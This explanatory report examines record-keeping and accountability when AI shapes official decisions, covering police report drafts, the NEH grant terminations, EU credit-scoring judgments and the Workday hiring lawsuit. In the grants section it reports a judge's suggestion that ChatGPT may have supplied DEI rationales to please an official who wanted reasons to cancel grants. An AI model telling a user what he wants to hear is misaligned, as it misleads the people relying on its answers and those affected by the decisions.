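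The fists and the step towards the officer are missing from the AI's draft, so the officer seems to have added them himself. The audio would not have captured them, so she checks the video. If it shows Cole standing still with his hands open, the officer cannot blame the software for those details.

With only the signed report, she might still have found both problems by checking every sentence against the footage. But she would not have known which problem came from the software and which from the officer, and the remedy depends on that, as it did with the refused loan. The saved draft supports the regulators' view that existing methods can work if departments also keep the AI's output.

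### What the two texts leave out

The comparison can also give the wrong answer. If the officer had typed "clenched fists" into the box for extra details before he requested the draft, the phrase would probably have appeared in the saved AI text, and the lawyer would have attributed the officer's claim to the software. The guide tells officers to think of these details as "an informal memo for your eyes only". Axon does not store what officers type or dictate there, and the audit trail shows only whether they provided something. The draft that California preserves as the work of AI alone may therefore contain the officer's words, with no way to tell which words are his.

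An unchanged sentence also doesn't show whether the officer checked it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people reporting faults in AI systems, participants who had an AI report-writer available submitted 150 of 160 reports without edits. They were not police officers describing events they had witnessed, so the rate may not apply to police reports. Edits are also poor evidence that an officer read the draft, because Draft One's minimum-change setting counts words that the officer only moves.

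There is some indirect evidence that officers check the drafts. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, ran a randomised trial with 85 participants in one department's patrol division and found that AI assistance did not make report writing faster. Officers who signed drafts unread should have finished sooner. Adams says in the RTI International podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers believed the tool had saved them time when surveyed later. Axon disputes the trial's finding. It told Proof News, for *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes each, a figure it based on the experience of many agencies.

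Even an officer who reads an AI's draft carefully may remember the incident differently afterwards. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report, which contained false details for some of them, and then took memory tests. The false details damaged their memory of the incident, but actively looking for errors or watching body-camera footage largely reduced the effect. The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there may have a stronger memory that is harder to distort.

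If Cole's officer comes to remember a confession because he read "admitted", he will sincerely confirm it in court, and the two texts will match his testimony. To detect the change, the lawyer would need an account the officer gave before seeing the draft. On the same podcast, Adams recommended that officers begin with their own notes or spoken words and let the AI tidy them up. Draft One has a box for this, but Axon discards the contents. By default, people in a newly created user role can generate drafts from transcripts but cannot watch the video until an administrator permits it.

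Comparing the AI's first draft with the final report doesn't help when both omit the same thing. Suppose a neighbour told a second officer that he had lent Cole the bicycle, and only the second officer's camera recorded the conversation. The first officer used his own recording, so neither version mentions the loan. The audit trail lists the recording he used, but the lawyer would have to know about the other one to notice that it was missing. In the blind experiment, supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them at the usual rate.

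In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that a company selling several police technologies has reason to keep its other products out of reports or make them look good. He does not describe a known case. If a company did keep a product out, the saved draft would contain the same omission as the signed report. An investigator would need the model's instructions, or many reports and their recordings, to find the pattern.

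### Compliance in 2026

The public evidence of compliance consists mostly of policies. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department repeats the law's requirements, including the one to keep the first draft, in *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. On the last day before the law took effect, the San Diego Police Department issued an order, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), telling officers that it authorised no generative AI for writing reports.

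The department soon softened that position. In July 2026 it asked companies for information about AI report-writing tools, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). Disclosure has also become an issue outside California. In November, Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in their written accounts.

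A policy does not prove that a department switched on Axon's retention setting or that its officers disclose every use. Outsiders will find this hard to check because California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting such records. Journalists cannot simply request drafts in bulk and compare them with the signed versions. Defence lawyers will probably do most of the checking, client by client.

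## Humanities grants: ChatGPT's answers behind the termination letters

California passed its law because police were using software that discarded the AI's draft. No similar law applied to the federal officials who cancelled most of the humanities grants awarded under President Biden. But ChatGPT's part in the cancellations is documented in detail because the grantees sued and a judge made the government hand over its files.

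In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Congress created the agency in 1965 to support research, archives, museums and public education. The fullest account of the terminations is Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which a federal court in New York issued on May 7, 2026.

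### Choosing the grants

NEH staff made the first list. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", so the staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to those subjects.

On March 12, 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the President's executive office, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and made a spreadsheet with categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

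Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "N/A". He pasted each project's short description from the staff spreadsheet under a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters that started with "Yes." or "No." and then gave a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI and later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

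ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry had lobbied city governments. Its explanation was well over the 120-character limit and ended with the hashtag "#DEI". ChatGPT also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a whaling museum's exhibition that the applicants had described as "inclusive".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible if he made the requests in one long conversation, or if ChatGPT could draw on earlier ones. A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt, since almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture or identity. An investigator would need to know which model Fox used, its settings, and what else was in the conversation to test either explanation, but the opinion doesn't include these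 details.

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets used to select grants, under the heading "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff ratings. He sent the result to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. In an April 1 email, McDonald asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

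DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. By McMahon's count, 1,057 of the terminated grants had been marked as DEI, which leaves roughly 420 that DOGE cancelled without the mark. Cavanaugh agreed in his deposition that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to end a grant. Because the officials also wanted what McDonald called a "clean slate" after the Biden years, a "No" offered little protection. DOGE might therefore have cancelled many of the 1,057 even if Fox had never used ChatGPT.

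### The letter and the evidence

The grantees learned none of this from their termination letters, which were materially identical. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a plaintiff, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft, and says the NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. She could not have told from her letter whether ChatGPT had flagged her project.

| | Termination letter | Evidence from discovery |
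|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The NEH | Fox and Cavanaugh, over McDonald's objections |
| Who signed and sent it | Michael McDonald, apparently | DOGE staff, who typed his signature and used an address outside the NEH |
| Reason for the termination | Agency priorities, the President's agenda and failure to comply with the grant's terms | A DEI label, or an award made under Biden |
| Material consulted | Not stated | Short descriptions in a spreadsheet |
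| Use of AI | Not mentioned | ChatGPT's answers, copied word for word |

The letter's claim about compliance was its most misleading part, because nobody had checked whether individual grantees were complying. The letter also told grantees that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible. Cavanaugh testified that the White House had not pressured DOGE to hurry, although Fox had told McDonald that pressure was coming "from the top".

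### Why judges usually stop at the official record

A person who challenges a federal agency's decision normally sees only the administrative record, which the agency itself compiles. Under a doctrine called the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise, and they generally apply this presumption to how the agency compiled the record.

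Courts are also reluctant to allow questioning of the officials themselves. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees the Secretary of Agriculture had set. A lower court let their lawyers question him about how he had studied the evidence and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this, comparing him to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a decision.

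Internal advice gets similar protection. A federal appeals court in Washington held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that documents reflecting an agency's deliberations before a decision are ordinarily not part of the administrative record, and that the agency does not have to list the ones it leaves out. The reasons courts give are mainly that they judge an agency on its official explanation, which makes its earlier debates irrelevant, and that staff will give franker advice if they don't expect to read it in court.

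These protections have limits. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed judges to question officials after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or when an agency has made no formal findings and there is no other way to review what it did. In 2019 the Court relied on evidence from outside the original record when it rejected as contrived the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. A judge can also order an agency to add material that its decision-makers considered but the record omits, even without proof that anyone lied about their motives.

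### From 27 documents to about 3,700

The government first produced 27 documents as the administrative record for the grants. McMahon ruled on December 18, 2025, that the documents contained no contemporaneous explanation of how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria, or what information those people reviewed.

Four days later, in a companion lawsuit, *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2025) found that the government had not made "a good faith review of the files" of everyone involved. She ordered it to search the files, including text messages, of every agency and person that had played a role. She also ordered McDonald, Fox, Cavanaugh and Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, to answer questions from the plaintiffs' lawyers under oath in depositions.

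The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 and withheld or redacted others. In February the two sides were still fighting over 96 of them. The government argued that some were confidential legal discussions and that others reflected internal deliberation. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) rejected all of these arguments. In one of the disputed emails, NEH leaders had acknowledged to DOGE that certain grants received no individual analysis.

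The new documents included the first evidence of the keyword searches and of ChatGPT. The first production may have contained ChatGPT's words without naming it. One exhibit with dozens or more of its explanations carries the prefix "NEH_AR", apparently for "administrative record". If that exhibit was among the original 27 documents, a reader would have had no reason to think that software wrote the explanations. McDonald certainly had this problem, since he read the rationales in his own copy of the spreadsheet and did not assume that ChatGPT was involved. Keeping an output on file can still mislead readers if nobody records where it came from.

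McMahon's rulings show how much difference the fuller evidence made. In July 2025, before any discovery, she found that the grantees would probably win their claim under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but she was not persuaded that they would probably prove DOGE had acted without legal authority. In May 2026, with the emails and testimony before her, she ruled for them on both points. The grantees added a claim of racial and sexual discrimination only after discovery, when they could cite the search terms and ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders could already see the political motive, but the grantees needed the internal files to prove who had made the decisions and how.

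Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages never turned up. One group of plaintiffs asked for sanctions. McMahon refused because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. A brokerage firm could have been fined just for missing business messages. A spreadsheet that Fox had made for his own convenience was probably better evidence of the AI's role than the lost messages would have been.

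### The "intermediary step" and the grounds of the ruling

Fox testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". The government's lawyers suggested that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to "The devil made me do it", the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase.

She reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. Fox had then pasted the explanations into his lists. Neither he nor the government could identify one case in which he had read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox defended particular answers when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked him about them. One concerned a documentary on the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in Louisiana. ChatGPT had flagged the film as DEI because the event affected "Black civil rights", and Fox agreed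 because the film was "focused on a singular race".

McMahon's conclusion does not depend on this evidence of careless copying, although the evidence made the case easy. She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become its own "for constitutional purposes". An official who checked every answer and agreed with it would be just as responsible. The EU's top court similarly held that a credit score is more than preparation for a lender's decision when the lender relies on it heavily.

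The terminations then failed on three grounds:

- **The First Amendment.** The government had cancelled grants because it associated them with a disfavoured viewpoint, or with the previous administration. It may choose its own message, but these grants paid for private people's speech.
- **The Fifth Amendment.** Its guarantee of equal protection limits federal discrimination by race, religion and sex, among other characteristics. McMahon held that DOGE had used these characteristics to select grants, and that the government's reasons would have failed even the most lenient test.
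- **Lack of statutory authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to the NEH's chair and had given DOGE none.

The saved answers were especially useful for the second ground. ChatGPT had answered "Yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans and "No" for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature. Comparing the two is a rough test of whether ethnicity affected the answer, because both projects concerned veterans and the explanation for the "Yes" cited the Chinese American experience. The projects also differed in other ways, so a stricter test would change only the ethnicity in a single description and run the prompt again.

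None of these grounds creates a duty to keep records. McMahon did not require agencies to save prompts, tell people when they use AI, or stop using it. If Fox had invented the same rationales himself, the terminations would have been just as unlawful. Her December ruling concerned which existing documents the government had to produce, and it would not have helped if Fox had closed the chat without copying anything. She also did not decide the grantees' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. Those claims would have been the natural place to ask whether an unexplained AI output can support an agency decision.

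McMahon ordered the government to rescind the letters and notify the grantees, but did not require it to pay them immediately. The government had 60 days to appeal. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, is separately appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of claims about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS (2026) said that the appeals court would hear arguments on May 29. The May ruling does not bind other courts because it is a trial judge's decision.

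### Should a model's answers count as deliberation?

The government had to disclose ChatGPT's answers because its first record was so poor. A more careful agency could produce a tidy record, leave out the AI's answers as internal deliberation, and rely on *Morgan* if anyone asked to question its officials. It is an open question whether agencies should be able to do this.

The case for protecting prompts is that officials may use chatbots to think through a decision. An official might ask for the best arguments against a plan she favours, or test an idea she soon abandons. Her prompts would show what worried her, as notes in a margin would, and an opponent could present a passing doubt as the real reason for her decision. If she expects a court to read them, she may stop asking or use a private account. The questions forbidden in *Morgan* included some about the Secretary's consultations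 with subordinates, and officials now use chatbots for some of the work subordinates do.

But ChatGPT will not become less frank because a judge might read its answers, so the argument from candour supports protecting only the person who typed the prompt. *Morgan* also fits poorly when an official copies an answer without considering it, because the rule protects the official's reasoning and the answer would reveal none of it. Producing a spreadsheet is less intrusive than questioning its author for a day, and might make the questioning unnecessary. In Fox's case, the government would also have difficulty claiming the deliberative privilege, which generally does not cover purely factual material, because his prompt told ChatGPT to respond "factually".

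Whether an official's exchange with ChatGPT is protected should depend on how she used it. A prompt that she applies to a thousand cases works as a rule for deciding them, even if she thinks of it as a private question. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), a freedom of information case, the Supreme Court refused to let an agency withhold memos that explained its final decisions, partly because they amounted to a body of secret law. By the same reasoning, a prompt used to sort real cases belongs in the record with its answers, while an exploratory conversation can stay protected. Officials and challengers would sometimes disagree about which kind of exchange took place, but judges already settle such disputes by reading the documents privately.

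### What federal records law requires

A court can see a prompt only if someone has kept it. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately. It covers recorded information in any form that an agency creates or receives in the course of public business and that is worth preserving as evidence of what the agency did. Its coverage therefore doesn't depend on whether a prompt is a communication, the question in the brokers' dispute.

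Under National Archives regulations, agencies must keep working files if their author circulated them to colleagues for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain the decision. ChatGPT's answers seem to meet both conditions, because Fox sent them to McDonald as the reasons for cancelling grants. The prompt is a harder case because McDonald never saw it, although it explains the answers better than anything else in the file. An agency might still have to keep it under the general duty to document decisions.

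The National Archives issued its guidance in August 2026, more than a year after the terminations, but its attention to whether an official relied on an AI output supports the same conclusion. The guidance does not make every prompt and output a permanent record. The government-wide disposal schedule allows agencies to destroy "intermediary" records, but not material needed as evidence of decision-making. Agencies should therefore keep answers used to choose which grants to cancel. But the person sorting the files has to recognise this, and an official who regards ChatGPT as an "intermediary step" may well file its answers as intermediary records.

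Outsiders can do little if he gets it wrong. The Supreme Court held in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) that private citizens cannot sue under the Act to recover records that an official has improperly removed. Enforcement falls mainly to the agency's head and the Archivist of the United States, who can ask the Attorney General to sue. The government maintains that DOGE is a purely advisory body within the President's office, and such bodies generally come under a separate records law that gives the President more control. But the NEH held the copies that Fox sent to McDonald, so the Act would apply to them whatever DOGE's status.

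## Credit scores: European courts treat the score as the decision

In the grants case, Judge McMahon could hold one government responsible for both ChatGPT's labels and the letters. Responsibility is harder to assign in lending, because the company that calculates a credit score and the bank that refuses the loan are often separate businesses, and each can blame the other.

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

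### Article 22 and the gap it left

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

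Other articles of the GDPR entitle a person who faces such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". OQ wanted this information, but she could get it only from someone who had made a fully automated decision. SCHUFA said it had made no decision. The lender could say that an employee had decided, and even one that admitted the decision was automated could not explain a score it had bought from someone else. The word "solely" had long concerned lawyers, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters.

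OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which took SCHUFA's side. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score could itself be the automated decision.

### How the Court found a decision in the score

In December 2023, the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court worked through the article's three conditions.

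There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but one of its introductory recitals says that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan.

The decision must rest solely on automated processing. The Court applied this requirement to how the score was produced, which was without human involvement, rather than to how the bank handled the application.

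The decision must also affect the person significantly, and to judge this the Court looked at how banks used the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score affected OQ significantly even though the bank sent the refusal.

The Court then checked this reading against the purpose of the law. If a score counted only as preparation for someone else's decision, agencies would escape Article 22, and applicants would have a right to an explanation that nobody could give them. The Court therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a third party "draws strongly" on when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

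The Court's formal ruling treats the agency's calculation of the score as the automated decision. Commentators sometimes attribute the decision to the lender instead, as in a legal commentary published by Mondaq. The difference matters because the agency has the information that applicants need.

The ruling also made such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court could identify only one possible basis for an exception, a section of German data protection law, and it doubted that the section was valid, partly because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the section was valid.

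### Explaining the procedure "actually applied"

Another case, from Austria, concerned what an agency must tell the applicant. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

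An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought the agency had told CK enough. The agency had told her nothing new since the ruling, and CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who said CK would need the data the agency had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

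In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the claimant had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The credit agency must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form, however complex its system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest the result.

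The word "actually" makes this a demand for faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reports what produced the result. "Equal weighting" might accurately describe some calculation, but it could not explain a very good score followed by a refusal. If the phone company had received a different profile, the agency would have to give CK that profile and explain why the two results differed.

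To explain a score faithfully, an agency needs a record of the score it sent, and of the applicant's data and the scoring system as they stood at the time. Neither judgment directly requires agencies to keep these records. SCHUFA told the Court that it had already erased the score in OQ's case. The GDPR forbids companies to keep identifiable data for longer than they need it, but it also requires them to be able to demonstrate that they complied with its principles. An agency that erases a disputed score before anyone has examined it may be unable to demonstrate this, even if the erasure complied with the limit on keeping data.

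Both agencies had relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled that this blanket exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. CK might therefore never see the formula or other customers' scores, but a judge could use them to check the simple explanation she received.

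### A score of 580 and a cut-off of 600

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell an applicant how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is a counterfactual test applied to one input at a time.

Suppose a credit agency gives everyone 400 points and adds more for each of four facts. A bank refuses applicants who score below 600. Lena scores 580:

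| Input | Lena's record | Her points | Changed input | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | One | 40 | None | 650 |
| Credit cards opened in the past year | Three | 35 | One | 620 |
| Time at current address | Eight months | 45 | Over two years | 595 |
| Age of oldest account | Two years | 60 | Over five years | 590 |

A useful explanation for Lena would be: "You scored 580 and needed 600. We recorded one missed payment. Without it, you would have scored 650." If she knows that she paid that bill on time, she can find the receipt and challenge the entry. If she did miss the payment, she at least learns what kept her below the cut-off. She could have learned this from the formula only if she could work out which points applied to her.

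But writing those sentences may take information from both companies. The agency knows that Lena would have scored 650, and the bank knows that it required 600. The SCHUFA judgment requires the agency to explain the score, so Lena may still need the bank to tell her whether a higher one would have got her the loan.

A company can also choose to report whichever changed input suits it. It could truthfully tell Lena that she would have passed with fewer new cards, while leaving out a missed payment it had recorded by mistake. The GDPR partly remedies this by separately entitling her to a copy of her data, where she could find the error.

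Testing one input at a time can also miss combinations. Neither a longer stay at her address nor an older account would have been enough alone, but together they would have raised her score by 25 points to 605. Such combinations are easy to see in a table of points. In a machine-learning model, where the effect of one fact may depend on many others, the agency would have to rerun the model with several changes at once to find them.

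SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria, with points that consumers can add up themselves. That makes explanations like Lena's much easier to produce and check.

### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, which lenders call an "adverse action". The duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a score.

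Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. One accepted way to select them is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark.

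If applicants who narrowly passed averaged 105 points for missed payments and 60 for new cards, Lena was 65 points below them on the first and 25 on the second. An American bank would probably give her missed payments and new cards as its reasons. It would not have to tell her that removing the missed payment would have raised her score to 650, or that either change alone would have been enough. Applicants can get the American notice more quickly and reliably, but the European explanation can be more useful to someone who wants to contest the result.

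American law also divides responsibility differently. A lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must tell the applicant that the credit agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. This is similar to SCHUFA's defence, but here the law requires the statement. It does not leave the same gap, because the lender must give its own reasons and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

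For consumer loans, Regulation B also generally requires lenders to keep the application, the recorded information they used to evaluate it, and the notice for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That should cover the score and the data behind the refusal, though the regulation does not expressly require lenders to keep a copy of the model.

A statute requires lenders to give reasons, so regulators cannot abolish the duty by withdrawing guidance. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, told lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving reasons. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing other parts of the regulation, chiefly by ending liability for unintentional discriminatory effects, but it did not propose removing this duty.

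Neither the American nor the European system would easily help the loan applicant after an AI filtered her job contract out of her file. The officer's reason, irregular income, was specific and sincere, so it would probably satisfy an American inspector. In Europe, she could argue that the filtering was itself an automated decision, but she would first have to find out about it.

### How strong is "strongly", and who can prove it?

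The CJEU set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. It was enough that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court did not say whether 60% of cases would be enough. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the conclusion rested on a factual finding by the German court. A different finding about another bank could lead to the opposite result.

This is awkward for agencies because the same score could be an automated decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does, even though the agency does the same thing each time. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its clients had described its scores as important but usually not decisive on their own. Clients have an obvious reason to say this, and applicants have no records to contradict them.

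A high refusal rate doesn't show whether a bank is following the score either. If a bank refuses 95 out of every 100 people with low scores, many of those people may also have unpaid debts or unstable incomes, and a loan officer who never saw their scores might have refused most of them anyway.

A better test is to compare similar applicants on either side of the cut-off. Suppose the bank refuses 90% of applicants who score 595 but only 20% of those who score 605. Their finances are probably almost the same, so the jump would be strong evidence that the score decided most of these cases. An auditor could calculate the jump from the bank's records of scores and outcomes, without reading any messages. Experiments on hiring measure reliance more directly, by varying the recommendation people see.

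Lena could not run this test with one refusal letter, but a regulator could if the bank had kept the scores of both accepted and refused applicants. The SCHUFA judgment does not establish who must prove reliance, and in practice the answer may depend on whether a court or regulator is willing to demand the bank's data.

### Adding a person to approve the score

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal. This works less well after the SCHUFA judgment because the Court examined whether the calculation of the score was automated. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it made no difference that people at the banks might be involved, since they followed the scores in almost all cases. The employee's approval helps the lender only if she sometimes departs from the score.

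The law is less certain when a bank calculates its own scores. The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection when three parties are involved, and here there are only two. The bank has all the information and could argue that its employee, not its software, made the decision. EU data protection authorities had already warned in guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

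At least one national court had applied a similar standard before the SCHUFA judgment. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to block drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Judges can therefore recognize a nominal review, though they need evidence of what the reviewer did. A signature on every refusal does not provide that evidence, so a bank that wants to show real review would do better to record what its employees examined and how often they overruled the score.

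A bank could also use the score less directly, for example to decide which applications get quick approval and which wait for a sceptical specialist. The score would then influence many refusals without determining them, and it is unclear whether the bank would be drawing on it "strongly".

Some newer rules don't depend on whether the score counts as the decision. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The EU AI Act also includes a right to an explanation.

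### Article 22 after the rulings

In November 2025, seven years after OQ complained, the Wiesbaden court ruled in her favour, holding that SCHUFA had to explain how it had arrived at her particular score. In CK's case, the CJEU left the Vienna court to determine what Dun & Bradstreet still had to disclose. Few applicants would spend seven years contesting a refused loan, let alone a refused phone contract costing €10 a month.

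In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have reworded the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

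National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change but were willing to accept much of the second. The Council's April *Explanatory Note* (2026) describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition. A draft circulated in May (Council of the EU, 2026) also kept the existing right, but added in a recital that a company may automate a decision a human could have made.

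This would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use. A bank could automate refusals openly if it offered human intervention on request and explained its decisions. That would remove one incentive to employ nominal reviewers. But people would look at fewer applications before the bank refused them, and applicants would have to know about their right to a human review and use it.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has not settled its own, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the privacy campaign group noyb. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* reported on November 23 that negotiations between the institutions had not begun. The responsible EU commissioner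 hoped that Parliament would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser to a member of Parliament expected Parliament's internal negotiations to run past February. Until the institutions agree, the current Article 22 still applies as the Court interpreted it in the two judgments.

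## Hiring: human approval and the influence of AI recommendations

The EU's top court could treat a credit score as the decision because banks refused almost everyone with a low score. Hiring is harder to judge because employers usually say a recruiter considered the application and decided for herself. The employer's records may contain the AI's recommendation and the recruiter's decision, but not what she would have decided without the recommendation.

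### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and every employer turned him down. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

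Mobley's legal theory is disparate impact, which does not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. He must show that a protected group did significantly worse and that a practice he identifies caused the difference.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains how one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, works. It extracts the skills listed in a job posting and in an application, compares them, and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch the tool off or ignore it.

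Workday argued that it therefore recommends nobody and screens nobody out. Lin disagreed, because software can take part in a decision without being able to reject anyone by itself. Labelling an applicant "low" could count as Workday declining to recommend them. But she accepted that Workday would not be liable for software that only applied an employer's own criteria, like a spreadsheet an employer uses to sort applicants by age.

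In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. To qualify, an applicant must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending a hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the applicant automatically. Whether someone can join therefore depends on an intermediate judgment that the applicant never saw. Lin left the two sides to work out whether a rating of "good" or "fair" counts as a recommendation.

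Workday has since lost most of its attempts to narrow the case:

- In July 2025, Lin refused to exclude people screened with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday bought after Mobley sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).
- In March 2026, she held that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, the trade publication HR Dive reported.
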